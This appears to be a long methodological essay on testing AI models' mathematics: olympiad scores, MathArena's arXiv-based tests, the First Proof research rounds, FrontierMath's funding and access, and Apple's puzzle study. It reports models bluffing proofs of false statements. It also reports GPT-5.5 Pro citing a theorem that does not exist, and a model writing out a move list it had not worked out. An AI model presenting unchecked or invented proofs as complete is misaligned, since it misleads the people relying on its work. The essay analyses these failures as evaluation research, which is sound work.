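The IMO's own judges graded Google's proofs and certified the score. OpenAI, which had not entered, announced the same score two days before Google. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran its own test on the published problems, in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet or other tools. MWN Lifestyle reported that former olympiad medallists reviewed the proofs. A company that tests itself can choose not to publish a bad result, so announcements like this are poor evidence of how often a model succeeds. This matters less when the claim is that no model can do something, because one genuine success refutes it.

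At the same time, publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that "top models" scored slightly less than 40% at IMO 2025. This result applies only to the models they could test. GDN Online reported that OpenAI had said it would not release a model with the higher level of mathematical ability for several months. Outside researchers can test only released models, so they should include the word "released" in any claim about what models cannot do.

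In July 2026 two Chinese companies reported full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42, and Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their proofs by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules barred human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its proofs. This account comes from the company, whereas in 2025 the IMO's president publicly confirmed Google's score.

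An informal test gave the same result. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and said on LinkedIn that all four scored 42. The article does not name a grader, and the problems were already public. His post would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the other results.

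The closest repeat of the original test is Dekoninck and colleagues' run of USAMO 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. GPT-5.5 later reached 98.2%, but it came out the month after the contest. Unlike in 2025, three language models graded each proof against a detailed scheme, and people then reviewed every solution alongside the models' comments. For the two geometry problems, the reviewers assumed the grading models had found all the errors, because some proofs ran to pages of algebra. Some scores may therefore be too high, though hardly by enough to explain a rise from 5% or 25% to 95%.

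Automated grading had improved as well. GPT-5.4's scores for three models, including itself, were within a percentage point of the human-reviewed ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.1%, compared with 47.0% after human review.

Official juries graded models' proofs for two university contests in late 2025. The organisers of Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition did not tell the graders that a model had written some of the proofs, which is the best protection against bias in any of these tests. The graders of the Putnam, a competition for American undergraduates, knew that models had written the proofs but not which models. A DeepSeek model with a harness scored 86% on the Putnam, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

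### From one contest to a monthly test

MathArena, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, turned the USAMO test into a regular procedure. Balunovic and colleagues tested models on each new contest as soon as possible and put a warning next to any model released after the contest. By late 2025 they had covered more than 50 models and 162 problems. They also found strong signs that most leading models had trained on AIME 2024, then one of the most widely used tests of mathematical reasoning.

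Using new contests does not entirely remove the risk of contamination. Balunovic and colleagues rely on organisers to check that problems are original, but organisers can miss earlier versions. In February 2025 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos posted that he had found near-copies of some of the new AIME problems on public websites.

The contests then became too easy. GPT-5.5 reached 97% on AIME 2026, and MathArena moved on to questions from papers newly posted to the online archive arXiv. Its current tests are:

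- **ArXivMath**, which asks for the exact answer to a question that a recent paper settled. A new edition appears each month, and editions retire after three months.
- **BrokenArXiv**, also monthly, which asks the model to try to prove a statement that a recent paper shows to be false.
- **ArXivLean**, a quarterly test that asks for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

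The source papers are public, so a model that could search the web might find the answer there, which is not a risk with unpublished research questions. MathArena therefore runs the models without internet access, though since August 2026 they have been able to write and run programs locally.

A language model also writes the questions, and they may favour the model that wrote them. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, generated the September and October editions of BrokenArXiv and has the highest overall score. To check for favouritism, Dekoninck and colleagues had three models each write 65 ArXivMath questions from September's papers, without the usual human review. Four models then attempted all three sets and ranked in the same order on each. Gemini 4 Argon did worst on the questions it had written.

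BrokenArXiv tests for the "bluff" in the 2025 paper's title by asking models to prove false statements. A model gets no points for claiming a proof, two out of three for admitting that it has none, and three for recognising that the statement is false. On an early edition, from March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 13.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues then let models criticise and revise their proofs, which raised Gemini's score to 34.8% but GLM 5.1's only from 12.1% to 12.5%. They concluded that more fundamental changes might be needed, and this claim had better support than most because they had tried an obvious fix first. But on the August edition, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 and admitted that it had no proof in the other 91.

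A model that always gave up would score 67% on this test, so a high score does not by itself show that the model can tell true from false. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-6.1 Sol the true versions of 53 statements. It claimed a full proof in 66% of its attempts at the true statements and 2% of its attempts at the false ones. The four responses that got the truth value wrong all concerned one question and relied on a theorem published in 1996 that the new paper had just refuted.

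The best model on the September edition of ArXivLean, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of the statements. This score doesn't estimate the share of new theorems that models can prove, because the reviewers keep only statements whose proofs seem feasible to write in Lean. They select statements this way because models scored near zero without the selection.

### Failures that came from the set-up

Dekoninck and colleagues also list errors in their own tests that made models look worse than they were. Some of these errors stayed on the public leaderboard for a while.

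In September 2025 they allowed models to run code up to 20 times per problem on new Project Euler puzzles, which was plenty for the models of that time. Months later, a user suggested that this limit was lowering some open models' scores. Increasing it to 200 raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50%. The original limit had been the same for every model, but closed models used their runs more efficiently.

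Other causes were harder to guess. The phrase "think step by step", long a standard way to improve reasoning, made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. Claude Opus 4.6 kept running out of space on hard problems until the testers turned on a setting despite a software warning against it. Companies hosting OpenAI's open models ignored the high reasoning effort setting and always ran them at medium. The service for the GLM models cut off requests after a few minutes without output, so the models failed most often on the problems that took longest, which could easily have been mistaken for a limit on reasoning about hard problems.

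The testers noticed several of these faults because their scores were lower than the developer's, or because a model failed easy problems while solving harder ones. They now try to reproduce a developer's published results before releasing their own. A researcher with a new test has no published score to compare with, so they should first run the same set-up on an established benchmark as a positive control.

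The questions can be faulty too. For a set called Apex, MathArena looked for contest problems that four leading models had failed in every attempt. Of 24 late-stage candidates, half turned out to be faulty on closer checking. Choosing questions that models fail also favors faulty questions, since no model can reliably give the "right" answer when a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. Models have since reached 80% on the 12 that remained.

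### What renewal costs and what it changes

Creating a new ArXivMath edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. MathArena still skipped the July 2026 edition because it lacked the money to create it and run the models on it. Running the models is probably the larger expense. At the average costs Dekoninck and colleagues report, one attempt at each of the 373 active questions would cost about $400 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $4,300 with Gemini 4 Argon.

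They also write that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent", which suggests that contamination is small. The editions are too short to rule out a modest effect. For example, a difference of up to about 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5's scores on the August and October editions could be due to chance. Editions also retire so quickly that most of the questions from before a model's release probably appeared after its training data cutoff. The comparison is therefore better evidence that early retirement works than that old questions would be safe to use.

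MathArena's top overall score rose from just under 20%, for GPT-5, to 80.6%, for GPT-6.1 Sol, in about a year. Not every model has attempted every question, so the calculation fills the gaps with a statistical model that estimates the chance of a correct answer as

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Older models' scores on questions from autumn 2026 probably consist largely of such predictions. To test the method, Dekoninck and colleagues hid scores they already had and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were off by 5.5 percentage points on average. That is too much for ranking models that are close together, but it is small beside a rise of 60 points.

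Comparisons over time face a bigger difficulty because three things changed in August 2026. The questions became harder, with more of them from papers that settled open problems. The models gained tools for computation. A language model also replaced the program that had compared final answers, but this probably matters little, since the new grader gave the correct verdict on 99.65% of responses to earlier editions. Harder questions lower scores and tools raise them, so the difference between raw scores from before and after the changes doesn't directly measure progress. The statistical model can link the two periods through models that attempted questions from both, but it gives each model a single ability. If tools help newer models more than older ones, the predictions for the older models will be wrong by an unknown amount.

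Running one or two old models on every new edition would largely solve this, because a drop in their scores would measure how much harder the questions had become. When the tools change too, the old models need to be run both with and without them.

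## Unpublished research mathematics in the three First Proof rounds

Olympiad problems are new when the contest begins, but they are meant for students to solve in a few hours. Research mathematicians also have unseen problems, because they prove smaller statements while working on a paper, and those proofs exist only in their own notes until the paper comes out. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing models on such statements. Each question had to come up naturally in a mathematician's own research. The mathematician had to have solved it, and the solution must never have appeared in public, including online or in talks.

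A model's failure to prove an open conjecture may not show a limitation in its reasoning, because the conjecture may be false or its proof may be too hard for anyone to find. The First Proof problems have already been solved, so the tester knows that each has a proof of a few pages.

### An open week in February 2026

On 5 February the eleven authors published ten questions from nine areas of mathematics, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They also posted the encrypted proofs, which they made readable on 13 February. Encryption kept the answers away from models that could search the web. It can also serve as a dated commitment, because anyone who later gets the key can check that the authors settled their answers before seeing any attempts.

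During that week, anyone could try the questions with any system. The authors asked for full transcripts but enforced no rules and graded nothing. They said the set was not yet a benchmark.

Abouzaid and colleagues had already tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, so the questions had reached two companies that would later attempt them. Each model had one attempt per question in these tests, and the team reported only that the best public systems struggled with many of them. The news site The Sociable reports that the models confidently offered proofs for all ten questions, and that two of the proofs were correct.

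The companies' unreleased systems did better. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI rates at least five of an internal model's ten proofs as likely correct (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI had also thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but withdrew that judgement after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems.

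The model was also still in training. OpenAI researcher James Lee recalled that it solved two problems at first and at least three more as training continued. The proofs were still secret, so the additional training could not have exposed the model to them. But a developer who watches a model improve on the test questions can choose when to stop and which version's attempts to publish, so a clean test requires freezing the model first.

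Google's team was stricter. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that they pasted the questions unchanged into two versions of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, and did not intervene until it had finished. They emailed the results to the organizers 52 minutes before the answers came out. Both versions offered proofs for the same six problems and none for the other four. According to the majority of experts the team consulted on each problem, one version solved four and the other five, and at least one version solved each of the six.

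The count of six depends on two judgements. First, the team used its own mathematical expertise to choose the preferred proofs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among many attempts can be a huge advantage, though here there were only two. Second, Problem 8 counted as solved on a five-to-two vote of experts. All seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps needed only minor revisions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), in its summary of earlier work, gave the result as six out of ten without qualification.

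The organizers had asked for proofs with no human input of mathematical ideas. The Sociable called the experts' role in OpenAI's entry "a point of scrutiny", with some reason. Telling a model which of its earlier strategies to retry is a mathematical judgement, even if the model came up with the strategy. A request for clarification is harder to classify because it may contain no mathematics, but Feng and colleagues point out that it takes an expert to know which step to ask about. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much the AI had done alone.

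Together, the two companies' lists cover eight problems, all except problems 1 and 3. The mathematician Daniel Litt gave roughly the same total in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, and said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage."

The February results were enough to refute the claim that no model can prove a research lemma on its own. Aletheia's proofs of problem 9, for example, had no human input, came before the answers were released, and satisfied every expert consulted. But we can't calculate a success rate from the February round, because nobody knows how many attempts went unpublished.

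### What changed for June

For the second round, the organizers set up a foundation and ran all the tests themselves on servers they controlled. Under the rules in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each system had to consist of code calling models that were publicly available by 28 May. It received all ten questions at once and had 24 hours to answer them without further input. The organizers published the code, logs, costs and answers.

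*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that the rule on public models excluded Aletheia. The rule also removed a difficulty with February's results, in which companies' internal efforts had far outperformed their public models, according to Scientific American. Four systems took part. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and university teams entered three harnesses: ProofCouncil (led from ETH Zurich), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton).

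The systems had internet access, so the test depended on the proofs never having been online. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that kept no record of the queries. In late April they used that service to try the candidate problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They wanted to remove problems that a model misunderstood, or could solve by a standard approach or from a nearby published proof. They discarded two, both because a model had found a route to a solution through existing literature. None of the models solved any of the ten problems the organizers finally chose. The contributors did not try GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available without data retention.

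Thirty referees graded the answers, with two or three experts for each. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names. Referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the editors then settled on one verdict. The top two grades counted as a pass. Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor from major revisions, so the organizers asked them whether a competent mathematician could fix the error without anyone having to check the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

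For each problem, the contributors also preregistered a statement describing what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. The table compares some of their estimates with the results.

| Problem | Difficulty, as stated beforehand | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours' work | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days, but not weeks | 3 of 4 |
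| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months of serious effort | 2 of the 3 that answered |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of the author's time | 0 of 4 |

The time people spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. The proof that took two mathematicians months could be obtained with a single prompt. Every system failed on a problem that had taken one person two weeks of part-time work. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said in the report by 王 that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, but that she thought their proofs were further from the published literature. This is plausible, but she said it after seeing the results. To test it, contributors would need to rate each problem's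 distance from published work before seeing any results.

### Six or seven out of ten

| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

Together, the four systems solved seven problems. ProofCouncil's total is uncertain because it returned nothing for problem 6, where OpenAI's service kept producing errors until the harness ran out of time. ProofCouncil had done at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem, and GPT-5.5 Pro's proof of problem 6 was essentially flawless, so the organizers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives ProofCouncil's total as "six or seven".

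Each way of counting has some merit. The official table gives six out of ten. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), written by the system's developers, leaves the problem out and compares six out of nine with GPT-5.5 Pro's four out of nine. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, "two more" than in the previous round, which implies an earlier score of seven. The gain between rounds was therefore two or three problems, depending on a choice made after the results were known. A preregistered rule for technical failures would have settled this, and it should also cover retries. A footnote on running times mentions that GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, which ProofCouncil did not get.

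Momus also had technical faults. Its team reported that at least four calls showed signs of a timeout or timing error that had corrupted the runs. Its one pass out of ten is weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro because nobody knows how many of the nine failures the software caused.

Problem 3 shows how much can depend on the wording of a question. The task was to determine for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and the full answer is unknown. The contributors had proved the inequality for all probabilities up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil missed that result but proved the inequality for several other values. Some of these results are apparently new, and all three referees recommended only minor revisions. The pass shows that ProofCouncil can do original work on such a question, but not that it could find the contributors' proof.

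The failures were often hard to spot. In its claimed proof of problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the theorem does not exist and amounts to the statement the model had to prove. Referees repeatedly found proofs that worked out routine steps in detail but, for the hardest step, cited only "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

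### Penalties for wrong answers in October

In the third round wrong answers could cost points. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, separately from exposition and attribution. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains, a blank or an admitted partial result scored 0. Suppose, for simplicity, that a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and that a system has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score for submitting is

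*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only if *p* is greater than one half, so a system that can judge its own proofs should leave the doubtful ones blank.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, which the organizers ran between 2 and 5 October. A problem counted as solved if its average correctness score was at least 0.5.

| System | Main model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
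| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The number of solved problems doesn't account for the penalties, because a blank and a wrong answer both count as unsolved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege left five problems blank. Siege therefore solved three of the five it attempted, and its low total partly reflects caution. A cautious system can also withhold correct proofs. In June, ProofCouncil's built-in critic rejected every version of its answer to problem 3, but the referees then passed that answer. A test of whether a model *can* prove something should therefore collect its best attempt even when it would otherwise decline to answer,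 and record its confidence separately.

MerLean did worse than a single prompt to one of the models it was built on. Sampling error may explain some of the gap, but the result is a reason not to assume that a harness always improves elicitation. It also limits what can be concluded from Humanize's score of zero. First Proof concluded that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are far behind the leading closed ones. Every Humanize submission contained major errors, and the referees generally thought Humanize was less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This is strong evidence about Kimi K3 in that harness, but one entry can't establish a limit for open-weight models as a class. First Proof plans to test them separately in January 2027.

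GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October cost $36 in total, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. In June the harness had cost 27 times as much as the single prompt. Because the price gap is so large, a claim about what models cannot do has to state a budget. "One prompt to GPT-6 Astra fails" and "nothing built on GPT-6 Astra succeeds" are different claims, and for two or three of the October problems the first is probably true and the second false.

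### What ten screened problems can show

Screening problems against existing models lowers the scores of later models. Suppose an older model can solve 8 of 20 candidate problems, and the organizers drop those 8. A new model that solves all 8 and half of the other 12 would solve 70% of the candidates but only 50% of the published problems. The effect was probably smaller in June. Gilbert, a contributor, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidates, and the tests on models removed only two.

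Screening can also bias the comparison between systems. Momus was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed on all ten June problems before the test began. The problems were also screened against GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.5 Pro. Bowman warned about test sets selected in this way.

Other design choices raise the scores. Every problem had a known solution, a short proof and a precise statement, and nobody asked the systems to find a good question or build a new theory. Results on open problems are much lower. Schmitt and colleagues gave ProofCouncil 30 unsolved problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich. Of the 21 answers that the researchers had reviewed, 5 were complete solutions and 2 more looked promising, although some of these runs used an earlier set-up that allowed fewer rounds of revision. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five systems on 68 open problems,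 chosen for interest and difficulty, from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero.

GPT-6 Astra's 70% in October and its 3% on the Erdős problems are both fair results, but they come from different populations of problems, neither of which represents research in general. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random from recent papers. This makes it much clearer what a score refers to, but some of the conjectures may be false or hopeless.

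Ten problems also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the October problems are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 35% to 93% for seven successes out of ten, and about 55% to nearly 100% for nine. ProofCouncil's two-problem lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck. Their results can have differed on at most four problems, and if a coin toss decided each of those, a split at least as uneven as the actual one would occur at least half the time. Humanize's zero is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, by the formula for a run of zeros. But the gap between nine and zero is far too large to be chance.

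Comparing the rounds is even harder. The maximum length of the human proofs rose from roughly five pages in February to eight in June and twelve in October. If longer proofs are harder to find, OpenAI's rise from five problems to seven understates its progress. But the fields and the scoring also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two later rounds. Even without these changes, two systems that each solve 60% of such problems would differ by two or more problems about half the time if tested on separate sets of ten. The organizers could measure progress by running both June's GPT-5.5 Pro and its successor on each new set.

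A problem with an unpublished answer may also closely resemble published work. Richard Schwartz, who wrote problem 2 for June, had recently published a proof of a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands. His problem moved the conjecture to a setting where the published theorem did not apply directly. In his preregistered statement, he wrote that a model would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his argument. Some of the proofs reused his labels and followed his text almost line by line, and two of them did not cite the paper.

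Adapting a difficult proof to a new setting is a real ability that mathematicians use constantly. Schwartz had expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, whereas someone without it might need years. The three successes therefore refute the claim that models cannot adapt such a proof, but they are weak evidence on whether a model could have found the central idea itself. Without the statement written in advance, one could easily have described the result either way afterwards. Problem 5 is better evidence of originality, because ProofCouncil's proof took a different route from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

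### Use the problems once, or keep them secret

First Proof publishes everything after each round, so others can check the grading, but nobody can safely reuse the problems to test later models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a September 2026 run of its own harness, Ansatz, on the June problems, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main model and web access turned off. The paper reports nine full solutions, including one for problem 4, which no system had passed in June. But the answers had been public for three months by then, and turning off web access removes only one route for leakage. The improvement may come from better models, a better harness, more time or contamination.

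Ansatz also reported nine out of ten on the October problems, this time with GPT-6 Astra. Contamination is a much smaller worry here, because that model was in use before the answers came out on 14 October. However, the grading is weaker, because a language model compared the final statements with the published answers and no expert refereed the proofs.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, protects its problems by keeping most of them private. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues describe it as several hundred unpublished problems, of which only 12 are public. Every answer is a number or a formula that a program can check, so Epoch AI can run the same set on each new model without recruiting referees. The protection is incomplete because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to a subset of the problems and solutions.

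Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had scored below 2%. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

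Even if OpenAI kept to that agreement, it could train on similar problems or pick the model version that scores best. If its lead over competitors were much larger on the problems it had seen than on the held-out problems, access would be a likely reason. The same comparison, applied to problems from before and after a training cutoff, separates contamination from differences in difficulty.

First Proof also accepts unrestricted donations from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not give them the problems in return. Contributors to the June round had to promise not to work for AI companies between March and September.

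The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Because GPT-6 Astra comes from the company with access to the benchmark, its score on the held-out problems would be stronger evidence.

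Nobody has to keep the answers to the Erdős set secret, because nobody has them yet and Lean checks every proof. But Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that controlled conditions do not remove contamination, since part of a solution may already be in the literature unnoticed.

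## Puzzle generators and the claim that reasoning collapses with complexity

Experts need weeks to produce ten new research problems, and nobody can safely reuse them after publication. Producing new puzzles takes much less work with a puzzle generator, a program that makes a puzzle from a size and a random seed. A second program checks the answer. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote generators for 44 kinds of task in *BeyondBench*, from arithmetic to Sudoku, each with more than 10^15 possible instances by their count. Even if a model had trained on 10^12 instances of one task, the chance that a random new instance was among them would be at most one in a thousand.

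This protects against memorised answers, but the type of puzzle and the method for solving it can still be familiar. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, because they count a general strategy learned from similar problems as part of the ability they want to measure. Instances can also differ very little, even when there are many of them. One of their tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They count more than 10^18 instances, but that number includes different labels for the pegs, and twelve disks can stand on three pegs in only 3^12 = 531,441 legal ways.

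### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple in June 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It studied reasoning models, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers used puzzles partly because they suspected that the usual mathematics tests were contaminated. They suspected this because models had done worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, although people had done better.

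| Puzzle | Task at size *n* | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2^*n* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in line with *n* |
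| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of blocks as one interleaved stack | Grows roughly in line with *n* |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned on and off, compared DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Each model gave 25 answers for each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

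On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the point of collapse, although they were far below their token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and may face fundamental barriers.

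Shojaee and colleagues chose the puzzles to avoid contamination, but the instances were hardly new. Each size had a single standard starting position, so all 25 answers for eight disks were attempts at the same famous puzzle. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 11% on that puzzle, and is weak evidence about other arrangements of eight disks. They also used familiarity to explain why Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) almost every time but failed River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves), suggesting that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

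### Does the answer fit?

The most popular reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), calculated how long a full answer to the Tower of Hanoi has to be. One move takes about 10 tokens in the format Apple asked for.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

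A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the answer for 13 disks, even if it does no reasoning first. A replication quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* gives limits of 100,000 tokens for o3-mini and 128,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so none of these models can write out the answer for 14 disks. Apple's team has since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The limit doesn't explain the collapse, though, because an answer for eight disks needs only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they reached the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of the 255.

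Some of the failures on larger puzzles were closer to refusals. Lawrence Chan reran the test for an essay, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that a manual solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working it out. This is probably why the reasoning tokens declined, at least for that model. In METR's terms, this behavior is a spurious bottleneck. It doesn't explain the errors at seven and eight disks, where the model did try to work out the moves.

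Those errors may just have added up. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *m* moves is *q*^*m*. With *q* = 0.99, that is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks would show a collapse even though the model was equally accurate on every move. With this 1% error rate, the first mistake comes at move 100 on average, about where Shojaee and colleagues found it for ten disks. They thought it inconsistent that a model sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. At a constant error rate of 1%, each outcome would occur in more than a third of attempts.

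They did test one version of this explanation. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and the team turned this off for DeepSeek-R1. The model still collapsed, so random choice of tokens is not the main cause. But a model that always picks its most probable token can still make mistakes, and these accumulate in the same way. Turning off the randomness also moved the collapse in Blocks World from 30 blocks to 4, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold.

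The team also reports DeepSeek-R1's normal accuracy on eight disks in that experiment as 18.2%. With 25 answers, every score should be a multiple of 4%. The mismatch may be because the team filtered out answers that did not follow the requested format. A preregistered exclusion rule, with a count of the excluded answers, would let readers see how much the filtering affected the results.

### Crossings that nobody can make

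The River Crossing puzzle had a worse fault. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the rule for when it has a solution. With *n* pairs and *k* seats in the boat, the puzzle is solvable if *k* is at least 4, or if

*n* ≤ 2*k* − 1

A boat with three seats can take at most five pairs across. The first version of Apple's paper tested six or more pairs with three seats and scored every answer as a failure. These scores are not evidence about reasoning, because no answer could have passed. Lawsen argued that the scoring penalised models for correctly recognising an impossible puzzle, but gave no example of a model that had done so.

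A solvability check would have caught the error before anyone ran a model. With six pairs, there are twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, which makes 2^13 = 8,192 positions. A program can search all of them almost instantly. The revised paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It explains that larger ones need a four-seat boat, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure", but does not state that the earlier puzzles had no solution.

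The paper's defenders can rightly reply that the models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. These puzzles are solvable and their answers are short. A model that got 99% of moves right would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time, so accumulated errors don't explain these failures either. These failures are much better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi results that something was wrong with the reasoning itself.

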